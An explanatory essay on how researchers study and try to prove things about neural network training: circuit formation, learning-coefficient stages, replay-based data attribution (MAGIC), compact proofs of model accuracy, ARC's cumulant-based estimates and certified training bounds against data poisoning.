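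Tigges and colleagues used path patching to find out whether the method had changed along with the heads. They replaced the signal from one group of heads with the signal those heads produce for a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, let the change travel only along a chosen route, and measured the effect on the output. They then divided this by the effect of disrupting everything that could have used that route. The name movers and the heads that lower the repeated name accounted for more than 70% of the effect in their step, and the other groups generally for more than half. These figures stayed fairly stable from the time the circuit formed until the end of training, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

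This is coarse-graining in a loose sense, because the three-step description stays valid while the heads that carry out the steps change. But in Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata, the simplified states followed their own rule, so the next state could be calculated from the current one. Nobody has such a rule for circuits. Tigges and colleagues can say that a circuit, once formed, will probably keep working the same way, but they can't calculate which head will fail next or when.

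Trott describes a similar study of words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a Pythia model with 14 million weights, some heads began to attend to the adjective at the same time as the model began to tell the meanings apart. To test whether these heads were responsible, Trott and a co-author disabled them at every checkpoint. This reduced performance only at checkpoints after the ability had appeared. The effect was smaller in larger models, apparently because other heads did the same thing.

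Researchers have to intervene in training to find out what makes an ability develop, as Singh and colleagues did for induction heads. Biderman and colleagues describe one such experiment on language models, by Angelica Chen and colleagues in 2024. In ordinary training, the models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and then their grammatical abilities jumped. When the researchers changed when the representation developed, the jump was affected too. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of saved checkpoints, but each test requires new training runs.

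### Measuring flat directions

Unlike features and circuits, the local learning coefficient is useful even to someone who doesn't know what to look for, because it depends only on how the loss responds to small changes in a checkpoint's weights. Roughly, it measures how many directions the weights can move in while leaving the loss nearly unchanged.

The network with two weights in series has such a direction. Its loss, ½(uv − 1)², is zero along the whole curve uv = 1, which includes the points u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½. Within a small square around u = v = 1, the region where the loss is below some small number ε is a thin strip along this curve. The strip's width, and therefore its area, is proportional to √ε. If the loss were an ordinary bowl with a single lowest point, the region would be a disc with an area proportional to ε.

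The general rule, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor, is

share of nearby weights with almost the same loss ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the two-weight network. When we make ε a hundred times smaller, the region shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and only 10 in the second. A lower coefficient therefore means that more of the nearby changes are harmless.

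Nobody can measure such a region directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers estimate the coefficient by taking a random walk through the weights near a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and recording the average rise in loss. The estimate depends on the settings of the walk, so changes in the estimate over a training run are more informative than any single value.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of small transformers in two settings, language and regression from examples in the prompt. The researchers divided each run into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The language model had two attention layers and trained for 50,000 steps. It mostly learned pairs of tokens until about step 900 and longer phrases until about step 6,500. The heads that record the previous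 token then developed until about step 8,500, followed by the induction heads until about step 17,000. The coefficient fell slightly while the previous-token heads were forming, so by this measure the network became simpler as it improved.

Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, the coefficient doesn't require understanding the finished mechanism first, so it could reveal a change that doesn't show in the loss curve. It can't identify what changed, and the researchers had to use other measurements to find out. The evidence for a link is mainly that the stages match in time, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. A causal test would have to alter the shape of the loss around the weights without directly altering the mechanism, which seems hard to do cleanly.

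### Replaying a run to find out what the data did

The methods described so far compare saved states. Data attribution by replay instead goes through every step of a recorded run and estimates how the result would have differed without certain training examples. The best-known version is Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025).

It gives every training example an importance, which is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the example were missing. Some result of the training, such as the finished model's loss on one question, is then a function of these numbers. Its slope with respect to all of them is the metagradient. If g_i is the entry for example i, the prediction is

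result without some examples ≈ actual result − the sum of g_i over those examples

A model with one weight is enough to show the calculation. The weight starts at 0 and is also the model's output. One training example has the right answer 1 and the other has 3. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the learning rate is 0.1, and each step uses both examples. After two steps the weight has gone from 0 to 0.4 to 0.72. To estimate the influence of the second example, we add up what is left of its two pushes:

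- In step 1 it pushed the weight up by 0.3. Step 2 shrinks any earlier difference by a fifth, so 0.24 remains.
- In step 2 it pushed the weight up by 0.26, and all of this remains.

The total is 0.5, which gives a prediction of 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 for training without the second example. If we repeat the training without it, we get 0.19. The prediction is slightly off because a slope describes small changes, and removing one of two examples is a large change.

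For a real model, the program works backwards from the last step and needs every earlier state. *GUILD* (2026), a study that uses MAGIC to choose data for imitation learning, explains that the simplest approach would be to save the model after each step. For a billion weights and the Adam optimizer, that would take about 12 gigabytes per step, or 1.2 million gigabytes for 100,000 steps.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom et al., 2025) avoids this with a method called REPLAY. The basic idea is to save only some states and recompute the rest when needed. In a run of 10,000 steps, for instance, the program could save every hundredth state, rerun the last 100 steps, work backwards through them, delete their states and move on to the previous interval. It would hold about 200 states at once instead of 10,000 and run each step twice.

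According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a metagradient takes about as much computation as the training, and its predictions of the effect of removing data are nearly perfect. Most earlier methods only approximated the metagradient. One metagradient predicts the effect of removing any set of examples, but only on one measured result, so explaining the model's answers to 1,000 different questions takes 1,000 metagradients.

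MAGIC is therefore a shortcut to the results of runs that nobody has carried out. Once a developer has trained a model and computed one metagradient, they can estimate one result of each of thousands of slightly different runs by adding up numbers. The developer still has to carry out the original training run in full.

Replay works only if the program gets the same states as before when it recomputes an interval. Otherwise, the slopes will belong to a slightly different run. The developer therefore needs full states, the exact batches and repeatable arithmetic, much like a verifier who reruns part of a training record.

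The training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data changes the result roughly in proportion. Chaotic processes lack this property. In the logistic map with r = 4, for example, the slope after 25 rounds is typically around 2²⁵, or about 30 million. Multiplying this slope by a change of 0.001 in the starting value gives a predicted change of about 30,000, although x always stays between 0 and 1. A correct slope can therefore be useless for prediction. To avoid this problem, Engstrom and colleagues modify the training to make it smoother, and they have computed useful metagradients for models with up to 2 billion weights. If a run used a less suitable recipe, its developer may have to choose between explaining that run and training a smoother one.

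Biderman and colleagues point out that data seen late in training has more influence on the model, as in the example with one weight. MAGIC estimates how much an example affected one particular run, given where it occurred in that run. Other methods estimate the average effect over many runs with reshuffled data. The two estimates can be quite different, because an example that happened to come last may have affected this run a lot but have hardly any effect on average.

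### What remains unexplained

Crosscoders can make a feature seem to appear or vanish when the actual change in the model is smaller. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long stretches of repeated text, each active during a different part of training. After step 2,000, exactly one such feature was active at nearly every checkpoint, so the model had probably refined a single concept that the crosscoder divided into three. Smaller crosscoders divided it into fewer features.

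The date when a model learned induction also depends on what researchers count. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, Ge and colleagues found that features for the same kind of pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens. Both results may be right, because a feature and an attention head are different things.

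Other results raise doubts about the features themselves. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model when they start from different random weights. They can also find plausible features in an untrained network, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

Even a good set of features leaves out part of the activity. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the middle-layer activity of the Pythia model with their crosscoder's reconstruction, using three checkpoints in the crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The last increase means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 40%, so the features miss some of the activity the final model uses for prediction.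 Researchers also couldn't interpret all the features they found. Of the six top features that mattered mainly at BLOOM's last checkpoint, five had no recognizable meaning, and the sixth responded to punctuation.

Above all, these descriptions, like the phases of grokking, don't derive each state from the one before. None of the crosscoder studies calculates a feature's growth from the gradients. Data attribution does follow the updates, but it produces a number for each example and doesn't identify a mechanism. So prediction is limited too. According to Biderman and colleagues, without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably tell which passages it will memorize, even if the data and their order are known.

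Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability researchers neglect how training produced the structures they find. In their view, companies' needs and fears about advanced AI push researchers to explain why a finished model gave a particular answer. They accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but expect many of the same failures to return until researchers understand how training causes them.

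## Can an explanation be turned into a proof about training?

Most explanations of neural networks are persuasive but guarantee nothing. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay about a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Working with AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports that Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has doubts. He thinks it may be possible to explain some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee the explanation is complete.

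A computer can check that a network answers correctly on at least 95% of all inputs, if someone supplies a calculation that proves it. A good explanation of the network might make that calculation much shorter. However, a computer can't check the claim that a neuron detects pointy objects, because nobody has defined "pointy" for every possible image.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs for small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

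Each network has a single attention head, which divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 51, 52, 20, the 52 gets about 77% of the attention and the 51 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so the network's answer is 52.

A proof about such a network consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. People need to write the argument only once, and it is short compared with the record of the program's run. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

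The simplest program tries all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. This requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy.

A shorter proof uses the way the head mixes numbers to show that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more varied ones. To cover 7, 31, 52, 20, for example, the proof only has to check sequences such as 7, 7, 52, 20 and 31, 31, 52, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

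An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It assumes that the network handles every number well below the maximum as badly as it handles the worst of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
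| Treat all numbers well below the maximum alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The last two rows differ because taking the worst case of each term separately can weaken a guarantee, which is also a problem in proofs about training. Suppose a result is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But the lowest values of the two terms are 0 and −10, which add up to −10, even though y can't be both 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid part of this loss by moving most of what depends on a shared quantity into one term before taking the worst case.

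The guarantee also depends on how good the explanation is. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds in networks whose attention scores more closely fit the explanation "larger numbers get more attention". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test how accurate and simple an explanation is, no matter how people found it.

In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross applied this test to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The explanations other researchers had published for this task gave no useful bound. They may have been partly right, but they left out too much for a proof.

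### Why small errors add up

Every explanation leaves some part unexplained, and that part looks like noise. A proof has to hold even if the unexplained part has the worst possible effect, which is usually far from its actual effect.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small contributions to an output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1 or −1. But unless someone can show that the signs don't all agree, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the correct answer leads by 5 before these contributions are counted, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly right.

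The table of attention scores that Gross and colleagues simplified is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Simplifying the whole table left only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would have made the proof shorter, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The actual error was smaller because the errors from the separate matrices cancel, but they couldn't explain why without multiplying out the matrices, which was the work they wanted to avoid.

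This was in a one-layer network. In a deep network, each layer can enlarge the worst-case error from the layer before. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the real errors stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on such estimates. It aims to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs.

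For example, suppose a single hidden ReLU unit receives 0.6 · x_1 + 0.8 · x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A standard formula then gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by averaging the unit's output over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

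The next layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU units don't follow a bell curve. In a wide network, though, each unit adds up so many of them that its input is close to a bell curve again. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks the remaining differences with cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. If it tracks them up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks like 1/n^K.

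For networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a small enough target error n times faster than sampling. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, comparing methods that use the same number of operations. With two hidden layers, the new method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, and with four by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the version with the most cumulants did worse than sampling. (The operation counts flatter the method somewhat. In actual running time it is often slower, because nobody has optimized the code.)

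The new method does best on rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about an event that happens once in 500,000 cases, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. With a similar amount of computation, the new method estimated the probabilities of such events to within about 30%.

ARC's estimates are not proofs, because they assume that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a reason they are related. A proof assumes the worst about anything it doesn't cover, while sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For the 10,000 small contributions, ARC's kind of estimate would be 0, with a likely error of about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for 100.

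This assumption can fail badly. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, and estimating this takes about three million samples instead of 10^18. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times higher. The example takes independence as known, but for a trained network, finding out whether the conditions are independent is most of the work.

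### From random to trained networks

The theorem about wide networks covers random weights, so it applies only to the start of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

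Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method that updates some "advice" at every training step, specifying which relationships in the weights the estimator now has to track. Nobody has such a method yet. ARC's public contest with AIcrowd also starts with random networks, because trained ones are "remarkably hard".

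The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need the training trajectory and not just the finished weights. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient method could recover the network's structure from them, but someone who watched the training could record each piece of structure as it formed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind.

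In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the regularity, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

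### Every set of weights that training could reach

Certified training proves limits on where training could have taken the weights if the data had been slightly different, for instance because somebody tampered with them. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a region that is certain to contain every set of final weights that could result. They assume that the initial weights, the order of the data and the settings stay the same, and that an attacker can change only a limited number of examples per batch, usually by a limited amount.

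In the simplest version, the region is a list of intervals, one for each weight. Suppose a model has one weight w, which is also its output, and one training example whose right answer y lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. With the loss ½(w − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the update rule is

w_new = w − 0.1 · (w − y)

If w starts at exactly 0, the gradient w − y is between −1.1 and −0.9, so the new weight is between 0.09 and 0.11.

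In the second step, w is uncertain too. The smallest possible gradient is 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01, and the largest is 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79. To be safe, the method combines the lowest weight with the largest gradient and the highest weight with the smallest gradient:

lowest: 0.09 − 0.1 · (−0.79) = 0.169

highest: 0.11 − 0.1 · (−1.01) = 0.211

The interval is correct but slightly too wide. It combines a weight of 0.09 with the largest gradient, which occurs only when w is 0.11. The same problem came up with the compact proofs, where one quantity could take two values at once. Training can only reach weights between 0.171 and 0.209.

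The excess then feeds on itself, because a wider interval for the weight gives a wider interval for the next gradient.

| Steps | Width of the computed interval | Width of the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.20 |

After fifty steps, the method guarantees only that the weight is between about −10.6 and 12.6, although it must actually be between 0.89 and 1.10.

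Networks with many weights have further sources of slack. The method picks the most harmful changes to the data separately for each weight, although no single attack could make all of them at once. Intervals also widen as they pass through the layers. Where training amplifies small differences, the true region itself grows, so even an exact calculation would give a wide region.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore get useful guarantees mainly for short runs with large batches. In one experiment, they continued training only one layer of a network for retinal scans, adding a disease absent from its earlier training data. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the accuracy before this extra training as long as an attacker could mislabel fewer than about 600 scans per batch. On handwritten digits, an older method always gave better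 guarantees, but it has to train 3,000 separate models and combine their answers.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to shapes other than boxes. A polytope, a region with flat sides, can represent the fact that two weights rise and fall together. Mixed-integer constraints can describe the reachable weights even more precisely, but using them requires solving NP-hard problems. The paper also covers removing training examples, which matters when people ask a company to delete their data.

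Computing the intervals usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. This saves no time for a single run, because the method goes through every step. But it also covers all the other runs that the limits allow, which are far too many to carry out. MAGIC, the replay method, predicts such runs much more precisely, but without a guarantee.

### What a proof about a whole run would need

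For the one-weight model there is a much better proof. We can rewrite the update rule as

w_new = 0.9 · w + 0.1 · y

so that w appears only once. In words, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the right answer. If w is at most 1.1, the new weight is at most 0.9 · 1.1 + 0.1 · 1.1 = 1.1, so no run that starts at 0 can ever go above 1.1, however long it lasts. The same reasoning puts the weight after T steps between 0.9 · (1 − 0.9^T) and 1.1 · (1 − 0.9^T). For T = 50 this gives 0.895 and 1.094, which is the true range. The proof is tight and takes a few lines for any number of steps, because it uses an explanation of what each step does.

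A proof of this kind for a real network would have several parts:

1. **A starting region** that contains the initial full state, including the optimizer memory.
2. **A rule for how the region moves** over many steps, with a proof that no run can leave it. The rule has to allow for rounding.
3. **A compact proof about the end**, showing that every network in the final region has the property in question.

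The first part is easy because the developer knows the initial state exactly. For the third part, certified training can already bound the outputs of every network whose weights lie in a given box, although the bounds are loose for deep networks. A compact proof that uses the finished mechanism might tighten these bounds, but so far each such proof covers only a single setting of the weights.

The second part is the main gap. Certified training moves the region one step at a time, and the region soon becomes too wide to be useful. The modular addition theorem by He and colleagues is an example of a better rule because it derives a unit's likely final frequency directly from its initial weights, though only in an idealized network. ARC's inductive step would do something similar for larger networks, but it would produce estimates, which can't serve as steps in a proof.

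The property also has to stay the same under small disturbances. Changing the last bit of one weight can change many of a network's individual answers, so a valid region could determine those answers only if it was almost as small as a single state. A guarantee about overall accuracy is more realistic.

Even a perfect theorem would only describe runs that follow the update rule. To apply it to a particular developer's network, someone would still have to verify that each training step followed the rule, by re-execution or with a zero-knowledge proof.

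### A predictive explanation is a shortcut

The brute-force proof for the transformers that find the largest number was to run them on every sequence, and for a claim about training it is to run the training. If someone can derive the same claim from the initial state with substantially less computation, they have by definition found a shortcut. So if an explanation lets us predict some property of a later state with substantially less computation than training takes, nobody can prove that this property has no shortcut.

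This applies only to explanations that replace the training run. Gross and colleagues' proofs replace the testing of a network that has already been trained. ARC's version for trained networks would build the explanation during training, using a comparable amount of computation, so it could succeed completely without saving any training steps. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't replace the run either.

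The effort needed to find the explanation also matters. ARC noticed that its first definition allowed an "explanation" that simply stated the answer. To rule this out, it required good estimates for questions picked at random after the explanation was fixed. For training, the equivalent of stating the answer is a program that prints the final weights. If people can find an explanation only by finishing a training run, it isn't a shortcut for that run, though it may be one for the next. Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism in one of their networks and then used it in proofs about all 151. If an explanation of how one network trains applied to other seeds in the same way, it would provide a shortcut for those runs.

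A successful explanation shows that training has a shortcut, but only to the property it predicts and only for the runs it covers. In He and colleagues' network, there is a shortcut to a unit's likely final frequency, but there might still be none to the exact final weights.

Failure is much weaker evidence. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their guarantee fell to almost nothing for networks that were right more than 99.9% of the time. The interval method gave a width of 23.3 for a weight that could vary by only 0.2, and one line of algebra removed the problem. In both cases the method failed on a system with a simple, predictable pattern. A shortcut may also exist without any explanation, as with RELEX. So if researchers fail for years to explain some property of training, developers have a reason to expect that predicting it will be hard, but no lower bound on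 the computation needed to predict it.
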